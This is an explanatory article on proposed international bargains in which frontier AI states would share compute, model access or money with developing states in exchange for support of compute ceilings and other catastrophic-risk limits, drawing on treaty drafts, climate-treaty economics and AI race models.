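# Benefit-sharing bargains offered in exchange for support of AI risk limits

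## What is a benefit-sharing bargain, and what would each side give?

A benefit-sharing bargain is a proposed kind of international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI). Countries that build the most advanced systems would share some of the benefits, such as computing power, use of the models or money. In return, the recipients would support or obey rules for preventing a catastrophe. So far the idea exists mainly in draft treaties and policy papers. These proposals draw on nuclear diplomacy, above all the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promised help with civilian nuclear technology to states that renounced nuclear weapons.

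*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes one such bargain. It was drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. A country that joined would forbid anyone on its territory to train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. (A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and the total used in training roughly measures a model's scale.) Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring by the coalition's authorities. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility; 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. In exchange, the country could receive security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Scher and colleagues suggest economic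 sanctions for governments that still refuse to join.

The ceiling on training is an example of a catastrophic limit: a rule against building, releasing or using AI beyond a stated level of capability or computing power, because of the risk of mass harm or loss of control. A strict limit applies at a lower level and allows fewer exceptions; a loose one applies at a higher level or allows more. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), a policy paper from the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, also proposes binding rules together with a promise of access. Its rules would start only somewhere between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred to a thousand times as much computing as Scher and colleagues would allow, and only for systems that had also shown capabilities well beyond anything before them. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, at roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is about four times over the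 stricter ceiling and far below Stauffacher's threshold, so two governments that both support "limits on AI" could still disagree widely about which systems to restrict.

The givers in such a bargain are frontier states, the countries that host the companies building the most advanced general-purpose models. At present these are mainly the United States and China. The recipients of most interest are developing states, meaning low- and middle-income countries that do not build such models.

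### What frontier states could share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), defines benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up other countries' access to AI's economic or broader social benefits. The definition covers only deliberate efforts, so it excludes ordinary sales of a chatbot abroad, although these spread benefits too. The more recent *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) adds that the sharing takes place "under conditions of safety" and makes the non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities one of its pillars. Safe sharing is an attractive goal, but including safety in the definition makes analysis awkward because it assumes that access and limits go together, which is the point in dispute.

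Dennis and colleagues sort the options by the stage of production at which sharing happens. A frontier state can share the *resources* that go into AI: compute (the chips and data centres that train and run models), data, skilled people, and knowledge of training methods. For example, several governments could fund a common pool of compute and open it to outside developers, much as states pooled money for the particle-physics laboratory CERN. A frontier state can also share *access* to finished models, for instance by subsidising subscriptions. A ChatGPT Plus account cost $20 a month worldwide in January 2025, so a year's subscription came to at least a fifth of average annual income in low-income countries. Finally, it can share *proceeds*. Under the Windfall Clause, proposed in 2019, AI companies would pledge part of any profits above a very high threshold before earning them, and a trust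 or an international body could then distribute the money.

These options differ greatly in how much they could undermine a limit. Money doesn't help a country train a dangerous model until someone spends it on chips. If a model stays on its provider's computers, the provider can monitor how people use it and cut them off. Chips and training know-how, however, are the means of building what the limit forbids, and nobody can recall a model's weights (its trained parameters) once a developer has published them. Recent proposals reflect this difficulty. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), for example, recommends "controlled" cross-border flows of compute, algorithms and data to developing countries.

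Dennis and colleagues find three motives behind the calls for benefit sharing. Some people want economic growth in poorer countries. Others want technological self-determination, meaning a country's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology on its own terms. The third motive is geopolitical, where a frontier state shares because it wants something in return.

The geopolitical motive turns sharing into a bargain. A donor who cares only about growth in Ethiopia has no reason to cut off a subsidised model when Ethiopia declines to sign a treaty, but a government that wants the signature does. However, a frontier state may care less about limits on catastrophic AI risk than about gaining customers for its companies, allies against a rival, or help in keeping advanced chips away from that rival. China has invited countries of the Global South into WAICO, its new intergovernmental organisation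 for AI cooperation, and a commentary in Asia Times describes the invitation as worth taking seriously even though Beijing's interests shaped it. A small state might benefit from such an offer without ever discussing a limit on dangerous AI.

Conditions also conflict with self-determination. A recipient that must accept monitoring mechanisms in its chips, or promise not to build competing models, gains technology but loses some control over it. Dennis and colleagues describe a worse case, in which a frontier state first restricts trade in a technology that would have spread anyway, then offers to ease the restriction in exchange for concessions. The recipient then makes concessions to get technology it would have had without the restriction.

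### Benefit sharing and power sharing

How much a frontier state has to give depends on how much it asks for. In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on what the US government might trade, Justen (2024) distinguishes benefit sharing, which roughly preserves the balance of power between giver and recipient, from power sharing, which changes it. Benefit sharing includes financial aid and monitored use of a model a generation or more behind the best. Giving the recipient a frontier model's weights, offensive military technology or a veto over the giver's own AI decisions would be power sharing.

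Justen makes this distinction because ordinary benefits may not be enough when the other side must sacrifice something large, such as a domestic programme in advanced AI. If the United States asked China to stop its most advanced work, China would have to consider that the United States might later break its word, keep sole control of a powerful technology and leave China with little in return. Sharing power might remove that fear in a way that money would not. A developing state without a frontier programme gives up less today, so by the same logic it might accept benefits alone, at least while the limit does not interfere with its own plans.

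The line between sharing benefits and sharing power blurs in practice, as Justen acknowledges. A very lucrative and irrevocable stream of income is formally a financial benefit, but it can get the recipient most of what power would. A host gives up little control by inviting a country to an ethics working group and much more by granting it decision rights over the next model, yet diplomats can describe both as "a seat at the table". The effect also depends on the recipient. A data centre that would not change the balance of power between the United States and Malawi might change it considerably between the United States and a country with strong engineers and a dispute with its neighbour.

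Some critics object to the same feature that makes benefit sharing safe for the giver, which is that it does not shift power. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) argue in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that "sharing" may mirror dependency, and that on its present course it is more likely to reinforce American and Chinese dominance than to weaken it. If governments in developing states agree, they will press for transfers that do shift power, which are also the ones a strict limit can least accommodate.

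### What a developing state could give in return

A developing state has no frontier laboratory to close, so what it would give is less obvious. Votes and signatures are the easiest things for it to offer, and many states have yet to commit theirs. Dennis and colleagues cite a UN finding that 118 countries were party to none of seven prominent international AI initiatives outside the UN. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance has since made the UN the natural place to seek this support. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), from the NYU Center on International Cooperation, proposes a roadmap for that forum that would link governance to equitable access.

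Legitimacy is a related benefit that is harder to measure. Stauffacher argues that most nations will reject a regime if the countries that already have the technology seem to be keeping others from getting it. A limit that Brazil, Kenya and Indonesia defend in public is harder to dismiss as a deal two superpowers made for their own convenience.

The other contributions concern a state's own territory. A government can refuse to host forbidden projects, which matters even in countries that have no major AI companies today. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and that if the United States and China both paused without global enforcement, a developer elsewhere would probably catch up in a couple of years. A developer that cannot train a model at home also has a strong incentive to look for a country with cheap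 electricity and no rules.

A government can enforce the limit among its own companies and citizens. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, this would involve mandatory chip reporting, inspections, monitoring of electricity use, and police and intelligence work to find undeclared hardware. The government can also help curb smuggling by stopping restricted chips at its ports before they disappear from the monitoring system.

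This kind of help does more to support a limit than a vote does, but it is much harder to deliver. Stauffacher notes that most developing countries lack a dedicated AI regulator and that many lack even basic data-protection rules. A frontier state that wants inspections in such a country may first have to pay for an inspectorate there, so part of the benefit would go toward enabling the country to keep its promise.

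A few large developing states have another source of leverage, their customers. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that India, OpenAI's second-largest market in 2025, might be able to demand access on its own terms. Most countries have no comparable leverage.

### Joining, obeying and backing a stricter line

A state can join an agreement, obey it, or press for a stricter one, and people often mistake evidence of one for evidence of another. Joining is the easiest to observe, but it is the weakest evidence that a state supports limits. The National (2026) reported that 86 countries backed an AI declaration in India in February 2026, whose participants committed to promoting "voluntary, non-binding frameworks". The declaration was a real diplomatic result, but it set no limits for the signatories to obey.

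High compliance can also be misleading. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, the political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted as largely correct the finding that states generally comply with international regulatory agreements, even with little enforcement, but rejected the lesson other scholars drew from it. They argued that compliance is often high because of what states choose to put in their treaties. The better measure is a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. For example, a country with no large data centre will comply perfectly with a ceiling on training runs, but it would have done so without signing.

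Backing a stricter line means arguing or voting for a lower threshold or fewer exceptions when the rules are open to negotiation. Suppose a country accepts a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in exchange for a regional data centre, and admits inspectors. Some years later it votes to raise the ceiling to 10²⁵ because its engineers want to train a larger model in the national language. Because the country obeyed the rules throughout, the bargain would look successful if judged only by membership and violations, even though the country's vote loosened the limit.

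### What the bargain might change

Advocates predict that offering states access will increase their support for limits. Stauffacher makes the strongest claim, that no binding regime will materialise without a credible answer on access. Dennis and colleagues base their reasoning on a collective-action problem. All states may gain from a common safety standard, but each may fear that accepting it will stunt its own AI industry, and so stay out or evade the rules. Even when limits work, broad restrictions forgo potential benefits of the technology, as *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out. Access that depends on participation would make up for some of that loss. Chips for Peace, a proposal for a coalition that would compensate its members for the burdens of regulation, relies on the same logic. If the prediction is right, states with an offer of access should accept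 lower thresholds and more inspection than similar states without one.

Stauffacher, who prepared his short paper with the help of an AI model, does not test the claim. The limit he proposes is also loose, and he makes narrow binding rules a condition of success. His argument is therefore a reason to expect that access would help attract members to a loose agreement, but a much weaker reason to expect support for a strict one.

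The opposing prediction is that a promise of access commits frontier states to spreading the technology. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) argues that it may be hard to bring AI's benefits to poorer populations without also spreading dangerous AI, if the most powerful systems are general-purpose, have both peaceful and harmful uses, and proliferate easily. Sharing would also give every recipient a grievance whenever frontier states wanted to tighten the limit, because doing so would take back part of the access it was promised.

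How strongly such a promise binds the parties depends on its wording. Article VII of the draft *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would have each party collaborate in good faith on measures to distribute the potential benefits of safe AI globally. It sets no amount or date. A clause this weak would hardly force anyone to share benefits, but it is also hard to see who would sign because of it.

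The bargain may also have no effect on the limit, because frontier states would set the same one without it, and access would only make that limit more appealing to other states. *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, treats a minimum of trust between major powers as a requirement for international restraint and puts diplomacy between the United States and China first. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, those two countries are the initial members of the governing council, and the drafters expect a coalition that includes both to attract nearly all other states, some reluctantly.

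Developing states may also want limits for reasons of their own. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues argue in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* that such systems are likely to disproportionately affect Global South countries with weak institutions, recurring armed conflict or economies that depend on labour-intensive exports. A government that accepts this argument may be willing to sign without being offered benefits in return.

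Still, two governments may not be enough, even by Scher and colleagues' own account. They hold that a halt must extend to all countries, and they count on law enforcement in each member state to help find the chips. Washington and Beijing could set the threshold between them, but officials in many other countries would have to apply it.

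## When would an offer of access make limits stricter, and when looser?

Officials in those countries have little reason to apply a limit unless their governments gain from belonging to the agreement, and no court can compel them. Economists have studied the same problem in environmental treaties for decades. Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, points out that a state need not sign a treaty and that nobody can force it to comply once it has. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member must do better by staying in and complying than by leaving.

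A broad agreement is hard to sustain when outsiders share the benefit. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) illustrates this with one of Barrett's early models, in which ten identical countries pollute a shared environment. Each country bears the cost of its own cuts, but all ten benefit. Each earns 3,800 in arbitrary units with no agreement and would earn 20,000 with full cooperation. Yet an agreement is stable only with three members. A fourth country would earn 5,600 by joining and 6,200 by staying out, and a country that left a full agreement would earn 32,600. A limit on dangerous AI poses a similar problem to the extent that it also protects non-members.

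The usual remedy is a side payment, something of value given to a country so that joining leaves it no worse off than staying out. According to Barrett, if cooperation produces a total gain, side payments can divide it so that every country does better than with no agreement. But where an agreement must enforce itself, he finds that payments alone have "virtually no effect" on how much cooperation countries can sustain. The FAO's figures suggest why. Each of the ten members would need another 12,600 to make staying as attractive as leaving, and the money could come only from the other nine, who have the same reason to leave.

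*Cooperation among Asymmetric Countries* (Dong, 2012) surveys the theoretical work and concludes that payments do little among similar countries but often help among unlike ones, although no general result holds. The parties to an AI bargain would be very unlike. A sum that is trivial to the United States could matter a great deal to Kenya, and the United States might value Kenyan port inspections more than Kenya minds carrying them out. The bargain would somewhat resemble the climate clubs simulated in *Side-payments* (Sælen, 2016), where a few enthusiastic countries begin alone and pay others to join.

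An offer of access still needs continued funding. Barrett suggests that payments under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer moved the difficulty from getting rich states to cut their own emissions to getting them to pay poor states to cut theirs. If several frontier states shared the cost of AI access, each could hope that the others would cover it.

Payment can also be a concession on another issue, which is called issue linkage. For example, a government might restrict ivory sales in return for debt relief, which doesn't itself harm elephants. In a benefit-sharing bargain, the two issues are much more closely related. The recipient gives up some AI in return for other AI, and the same chips, engineers and models may be used for both.

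### An invented example

Suppose a strict limit would cost a developing state 10 a year in AI benefits that it would have to forgo. (All the numbers here are invented; the unit could be billions of dollars.) Joining would also reduce the state's exposure to catastrophe, by an amount that its government values at 4. The state joins if

payment + reduced risk > benefits forgone,

so it needs a payment of more than 10 − 4 = 6.

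A cash payment of 7 persuades the state to support the limit and leaves the state better off by 1. The limit stays the same because the payment doesn't legalize any forbidden system.

Access worth 7 works just as well if all of it lies below the limit. The giver might subsidise a medical model that runs on its own computers, along with translation and weather-forecasting tools, none of which comes near the limit. But suppose the giver discovers that it can lawfully deliver only 3, because the other 4 depends on a computing cluster that the limit forbids. The state would then gain 3 from access and 4 from reduced risk but lose 10, so it would do better outside the deal. Unless the giver can make up the difference in cash, it must break its promise or raise the limit. Raising the limit is tempting because it costs the giver's treasury nothing and pleases the recipient, but it weakens the protection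 for everyone else, including countries that had no part in the deal.

The compensation a state needs can also change after signing. If AI improves and the benefit the state forgoes grows to 16, it needs more than 12 to stay. The 7 originally agreed is then 5 short, even though everyone has kept to the agreement.

That calculation assumes the government values reduced risk at 4. If it came to fear advanced AI more and valued the reduction at 10, the benefits it would require for its support would fall back to 6. Abungu and colleagues claim that highly capable AI threatens poorer states disproportionately, and a government that believed this would ask for less.

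The benefit of 4 also counts only to the extent that it depends on this state's own decision. If the other members would keep the limit anyway, and the state could enjoy 3 of the 4 from outside, joining adds only 1 and the smallest offer the state would accept rises to 9. A small state whose absence would hardly weaken the limit may therefore ask for more than a giver has reason to offer.

### How access could make a limit stricter

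A government that stands to lose from a rule can ask for money or for an exemption. *Side Payments or Exemptions*, an article on climate treaties, argues that payments can be the more efficient and direct way to treat developing countries fairly. Unlike an exemption, compensation doesn't let anyone do what the rule forbids. With enough compensation, negotiators could set a lower, and therefore stricter, threshold than poorer states would otherwise tolerate.

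The article's argument depends on the countries that need paying being developing ones, which may not be true for AI. The states that lose most from a strict limit are those closest to building what it forbids, and Dennis and colleagues noted in January 2025 that companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates were also pursuing frontier capabilities. A coalition that spent its money only to buy restraint would send much of it to countries like France and the United Arab Emirates and little to countries like Malawi.

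An offer of access can also allow stricter limits if it is tied to inspection. If a shared data centre comes with chip accounting and resident inspectors, the coalition can monitor hardware that it might otherwise have had to search for. This makes a lower threshold for restricting training runs more practical, since there is little point in banning runs that nobody could detect.

The giver gains further leverage over the recipient if it can withdraw what it shares, as it can with hosted access, meaning use of a model that stays on its provider's computers. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, see a case for limiting users to hosted access to advanced AI, to keep the technology out of reach of malicious actors and rival states. They add that governments would have to establish the rules before the technology spreads. The giver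 can suspend service within hours of a violation, but money already spent and chips already installed give it no such leverage. Recipients will value the service less if they suspect that the giver might suspend it over an unrelated quarrel.

Excluding non-members might bring in states that no payment would. Barrett observes that when members impose trade sanctions on non-members, each country prefers to join once enough others have. Past that point, membership could grow without larger payments. But Barrett (2008) later warns, in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, that trade restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy. A frontier state that cut off a poor country's hospitals from AI because its government had refused to sign a treaty would have trouble defending the decision, and other governments might doubt that it would carry out the threat.

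Staying outside the bargain also has to leave a country worse off. Dennis and colleagues raise the possibility that markets will spread AI's benefits quickly enough to make benefit sharing redundant. In that case a country could stay outside, buy most of what it wanted and accept no limit.

### How access could make a limit looser

In the invented example, the giver can lawfully deliver only 3 of the 7 it promised, and this shortfall leads to exceptions. They would probably come one at a time, for projects such as a university cluster, a model for a national language, or a vaccine institute's larger training run. Each could be reasonable, and refusing any of them would mean breaking a promise. The treaty's threshold might stay the same while the list of projects allowed to exceed it grew.

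The wish for a large membership also pushes toward looser limits. In *Increasing Participation and Compliance in International Climate Change Agreements*, Stavins and Barrett found that cost-effective designs for cutting emissions were unlikely to attract wide participation and compliance, and that the designs states were likely to implement were far from cost-effective. A coalition that judges itself by how many members it has will be inclined to relax the rule that keeps the remaining states from joining.

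Putting access and the ceiling on training in separate agreements might be a partial defence, because a dispute over late deliveries wouldn't automatically reopen the ceiling. Barrett recommends a similar approach for climate change, with separate but linked agreements on individual gases. The AI agreements would also have to be linked so that access still depended on restraint, but it may be difficult to draft a link that does this without letting disputes over deliveries reopen the ceiling.

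Some kinds of access also improve the recipient's outside option, which is what it can get without the bargain. Engineers who learn to run a shared cluster can later run a national one. Before the transfer, the state may have given up little by promising not to train large models, since it couldn't train them anyway. Afterwards it gives up more. The increase from 10 to 16 could thus come from the bargain itself, because the giver's help raises what the recipient needs in return for continued support. Finished services have this effect much less. Dennis and colleagues count basic digital infrastructure and applications for development goals among the low-risk options, and neither does much to teach a country how to train a frontier model.

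Sharing also creates groups with a reason to oppose a lower threshold, such as a cloud company with contracts for twenty national data centres or a finance ministry that runs its tax system on the company's model. Even if they don't want dangerous AI, they might oppose the change because they want next year's upgrade.

The agency in charge may feel this pressure too, if governments ask it both to promote AI and to restrain it, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does with nuclear technology. An AI agency could show ministers the data centres it had opened, but would find it hard to prove that it had prevented a catastrophe. However, its promotional work might get its staff into facilities an agency that only did inspections would struggle to enter.

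### When the recipient is a rival

Transferring capability matters most when the giver and recipient are competing. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), a preliminary working paper, models two states racing to deploy a technology that gives the winner a decisive military or political advantage. Each state's knowledge is at level 1, 2 or 3 and has a fixed chance of rising by one level each round. Each state can see the other's level, and in each round it chooses whether to deploy the technology and, if so, how powerful a version.

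A state that deploys a more powerful version is more likely to win, but deploying at the limit of its knowledge also makes it more likely to cause a disaster that harms both sides. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can deploy it without risk.

If disaster strikes, each state gets −1. Otherwise the winner gets 0 and the loser gets −*e*. Enmity, *e*, is how much a state minds its rival's victory, and it lies between 0 and 1. This range reflects the assumption that a shared disaster is worse than losing.

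Consider two states tied at level 2, when knowledge advances slowly. If both wait for mastery, each has an even chance of losing and so expects −*e*/2. Alternatively, one of them can keep deploying a cautious version until something happens. Let *d* be the chance that an attempt causes a disaster, and *p* the chance that an attempt ends the race, by victory or by disaster. This state expects −*d*/*p*, so it prefers to wait only if

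*e* × *p* ≤ 2*d*.

If each attempt carries a 1% risk of disaster and a 20% chance of ending the race, the state waits only when hostility (*e*) is 0.1 or less.

A laggard at level 1 faces worse odds because it has no cautious version to deploy, and anything it uses is at the edge of its knowledge. In one numerical illustration in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, this raises the risk of disaster from 1% to 11% per attempt. Because of this higher risk, the paper's central result is that a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, holds back unless it catches up. Once it catches up, it can deploy something it understands better, and both states begin taking risks. Help that narrows the gap can therefore bring a state into a race it would otherwise have stayed out of.

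The result reverses when enmity is high and the laggard's cruder technology has a real chance of working. Such a laggard takes more risks while it is behind than after it catches up, because catching up lets it get the same performance more safely. Sharing might therefore reduce the danger. Stafford and colleagues warn against treating either result as general advice to widen or narrow gaps. Reducing hostility, or persuading both sides not to deploy, may do more good.

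Even help with safety can backfire in the model. In one example with fairly low enmity (*e* = 0.3), neither state deploys while one is behind if using the most powerful version carries a risk of disaster above about 20%. Below about 17%, both deploy their most powerful version at every stage. An improvement that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would make each attempt safer but raise the overall chance of disaster, because the states would take risks they had previously avoided. Large improvements don't have this drawback. A frontier state that offers safety research as a harmless benefit might therefore do better to wait until the research reduces the danger substantially.

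Neither state in this model can offer the other a deal, but Stafford and Trager (2022) allow one in *The IAEA Solution*, another preliminary paper. Both states can pay to do research, which yields useful discoveries but sometimes causes failures that harm both. At some unknown point, a discovery produces "transformative AI" and decides the race. The leader can share its older discoveries on condition that the laggard stops its own research. If either side breaks the agreement, the race resumes.

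Such a deal can hold without an outside enforcer, but sometimes only when the gap between the leader and the laggard is within a narrow range. In one example, both sides cooperate when the laggard is two discoveries behind. If it is only one behind, it would rather race, and if it is three behind, the leader no longer has enough reason to keep sharing. Perfect monitoring isn't always necessary, because the laggard may have nothing to gain from secret research when transformative AI is far off, or when failures are likely or damaging.

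Stafford and Trager also compare payment in technology with payment in cash, and their comparison makes the lesson of the invented example less certain. If the leader pays in cash, it goes on making discoveries and the gap widens until the laggard poses no threat and the leader can stop paying. A laggard that foresees this may refuse the deal at the outset. Where technology is the only workable payment, sharing it keeps the laggard close enough to break the limit and resume racing, which gives the leader a reason to honour the deal. In other cases, cash works and technology does not.

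The limit in this second model also binds only the laggard, while the leader continues its research and reaches transformative AI first. Such a bargain aims to prevent proliferation, and it isn't evidence that sharing can sustain a limit that binds everyone. Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute.

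### States that are not racing

Most developing states are neither leaders nor laggards in the sense of these models. Even the laggard in the model by Stafford and colleagues can deploy something that gives it a chance of outright victory. Malawi has nothing like that, and its government may not care much whether the United States or China comes first. Stafford and Trager's model is closer to Malawi's position, because in it a state that is far enough behind stays out of the race without being offered anything when near-term benefits are low. In such a case, the giver would get a signature, inspections at ports, or a refusal to host forbidden projects in return for its offer, rather than a rival's withdrawal.

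These models therefore don't support the fear that any sharing will start a race. For example, a subsidised medical model does not bring Malawi within reach of a decisive military advantage.

Race models become more relevant as a recipient grows more capable. Stafford and colleagues observe that the overall danger is often lowest when a laggard is too far behind to succeed even by cutting corners, and rises as the laggard starts to catch up. A large developing state with strong engineers could start to catch up during the life of a treaty. A recipient's rival may also be a neighbour. Two regional powers with similar capabilities and a border dispute fit the models' assumptions better than Malawi and the United States do, and giving a computing cluster to one of them could alarm the other.

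Several recipients might also advance together. In a three-state version of the model, risk is lowest with one leader and two laggards when enmity is relatively low or the laggards' technology is relatively ineffective. Under those conditions, helping both laggards catch up would increase the risk.

The first model, by Stafford and colleagues, leaves out cost. It assumes that progress happens at a fixed rate and that research is free, but lack of money is one of the main things keeping developing states out of frontier AI. A gift of compute removes that obstacle for a government that wants to compete but can't afford to. The model may therefore understate the effect of compute on such a country, though it has little bearing on the many governments that don't want to compete.

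### What each route would look like in practice

Signatures alone could not distinguish these routes, but states' later behaviour toward the threshold would be more informative, especially if similar states received different kinds of offer.

| Route | What one would expect to observe |
|---|---|
| Compensation | States that receive money accept a lower threshold or drop requests for exemptions; similar states without an offer do not |
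| Inspection as a condition | Inspectors enter sites that were closed to them, and the coalition then adopts a limit it could not have checked before |
| Access the giver can withdraw | A provider suspends service after a violation, and the recipient returns to compliance to regain it |
| Cost of exclusion | Holdouts join after members restrict their access, or soon after their main trading partners join |
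| Exceptions to honour a promise | Requests for exemptions cite promised deliveries, and approvals cluster around delivery dates |
| Transferred capability | Recipients of chips and training ask for larger permitted runs; recipients of cash or hosted access do so less often |
| Sellers and users | Companies and ministries with large contracts lobby against a lower threshold |
| An agency with two jobs | Money and staff move from inspection to promotion, and the agency reports violations by its largest recipients slowly |

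The strictness of a computing limit is better judged by what the permitted systems can do than by the threshold itself. As training methods improve, the same amount of computing produces a more capable model, so a ceiling fixed at 10²⁴ FLOP becomes looser in effect. A coalition that halved the figure might only offset those improvements.

Frontier states might also raise the threshold mainly to benefit their own companies, and cite the promise of access for developing states as the reason. If the coalition permits only a regional cluster that it had promised to build, the promise probably did loosen the limit, but it may have been just an excuse if the coalition also raises the threshold for laboratories in California and Hangzhou.

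## What do the treaty proposals modelled on nuclear agreements offer?

A frontier state will find it harder to use a promise as an excuse if the treaty spells out both the limit and the benefit. The main proposals for AI treaties are much more exact about limits than about benefits. Two of them set a ceiling in FLOP, but they offer only general commitments or lists of options for benefits, without amounts or dates.

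Most of the proposals follow a nuclear model that began with President Eisenhower's 1953 Atoms for Peace speech. The speech led to the creation of the IAEA and its safeguards, the inspections and accounting that check whether anyone is diverting peaceful nuclear technology to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty later barred its members from exporting nuclear material or processing equipment to countries outside those safeguards. The AI proposals apply this model to advanced chips instead of uranium.

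### Chips and markets as the lever

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a coalition led by the United States and its democratic allies. Most other states could join if they accepted three commitments. Each member would regulate advanced AI at home to prevent global catastrophes. The members that profit most from AI would fund programmes to spread its benefits, especially to members in the Global South. All members would also try to keep high-risk systems from non-members, mainly by controlling chip exports.

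The limit in this scheme depends on what a model can do. Developers would test a model for dangerous capabilities before release. The coalition would leave models without such capabilities to national law and set rules for whether and how developers could release the others. O'Keefe gives no threshold, because nobody yet knows how to solve all the safety problems that the standards would have to address.

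Under his proposal, a recipient could choose subsidised use of advanced models, help adapting them to local needs, computing capacity reserved for running them, support for building its own expertise, or cash. He sets no amounts for these benefits either, though he thinks the commitments must be ambitious. Many people in the Global South feel that the IAEA's programmes fell short of their promises, and China may offer technology with fewer conditions.

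A central body would write the standards and national regulators would apply them. The body's experts would inspect members, and members would also review one another, as countries do in the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. A state that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of frontier hardware and software. O'Keefe, writing in 2024, thought this threat would work because the United States and its allies then contributed more than 90% of the chip supply chain's value.

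*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes two institutions. An International AI Agency would write safety standards, monitor companies and data centres, and promote access to AI. A Secure Chips Agreement would forbid its members from exporting large quantities of the newest AI chips to any state the agency had not found compliant. A state could regain access by complying later. Stockpiling chips wouldn't help it for long, because each generation goes out of date within a few years.

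Belfield would let frontier AI development continue under regulation. Companies planning a training run above roughly 10²⁶ FLOP would notify their government and assess the risks, and might eventually need the government's approval. He expects this threshold to rise so that the rules keep affecting only a handful of systems. The limit is loose for countries inside the regime, but countries outside it could not buy enough of the newest chips to compete.

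Both schemes reward members with access to chips, whereas *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes rewarding them with access to markets. An International AI Organization would certify whole countries, and national regulators would supervise the companies. Certified countries would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling chips to those countries. The organisation could make these trade restrictions a condition of certification, so a country that stopped enforcing them could lose its own certificate.

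Such a rule could affect a country that has no AI industry. For example, a Kenyan flower exporter that plans its shipments with a model built in an uncertified country could lose its European customers, depending on how far back customs officials trace the supply chain. That risk would give Kenya's government a reason to steer businesses towards certified suppliers. Trager and colleagues want joining to place little burden on developing states, and suggest that the organisation could monitor companies for governments that lack the staff. They propose that either the same organisation or a separate one share safe AI technology.

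### Treaties with a fixed ceiling

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* is much stricter. Parties would ban the development, transfer, possession and use of AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate those above 10²¹. A hospital in Malawi could therefore not lawfully run DeepSeek-R1, which is above the ceiling, even if someone offered it for free.

The treaty's promise in Article VII to distribute AI's benefits is vague, and so are its provisions for inspection. Governments would report their own large concentrations of chips. They would negotiate "in good faith" over access for independent evaluators and an agency to verify compliance. If they suspected anyone of building a highly dangerous system, they would report it to the UN Security Council. Parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the ceiling, which they are expected to lower as training methods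 improve, according to the draft's summary.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would make large training runs conditional on audits. A network of AI safety institutes would oversee development above a compute threshold and could pause it if the risks were unacceptable.

Scher and colleagues use the same ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP as the compute-cap treaty but propose a far more detailed regime. They model their preamble on that of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including its stated aim of preserving access to a technology's benefits. Their draft would let people keep using existing models and would only cap further training of those models, at 10²³ FLOP. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the main ceiling, so the Malawian hospital could keep using today's AI, though it might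 wait decades for anything much better.

Members would also keep the right to own AI chips in large numbers, which the draft denies to everyone else. Under Article VI, chip sales between members would be approved by default, and sales to outsiders would be denied by default. Sales of chipmaking machines, even between members, would need the consent of both the United States and China, because a country could otherwise join, build a chip industry and leave.

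In return, members would accept very intrusive inspection. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to give written approval before a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP could start. If there were credible evidence of a hidden project, the two governments could jointly order a challenge inspection, and the host would have 24 hours to open the site. Each country could face up to 20 challenge inspections a year.

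Any country that pursued superintelligence, whether a member or not, could face sanctions, sabotage of its computers or, as a last resort, military strikes. A member could leave on 12 months' notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. This requirement addresses O'Keefe's worry that a country receiving shared benefits might abandon the agreement and keep the chips and model weights it had received.

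### What the promises are worth

| Proposal | Limit | Benefit for members | Who inspects | What happens to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Keefe | Safety standards for models with dangerous capabilities; no number | A menu, from subsidised models to cash; no amounts | Experts from a central body, and other members | Loss of access to advanced chips, and possibly to cloud computing and high-risk models |
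| Belfield | Checks on training runs above about 10²⁶ FLOP, a figure that rises over time | Permission to import the newest chips; help with skills and computing | An international agency, which monitors companies and data centres | No large purchases of the newest chips until they comply |
| Trager and colleagues | Minimum standards that states have yet to agree | Access to certified markets; sharing of safe AI by this organisation or another | An international organisation certifies countries; national regulators supervise companies | Import bans, and optional controls on chips |
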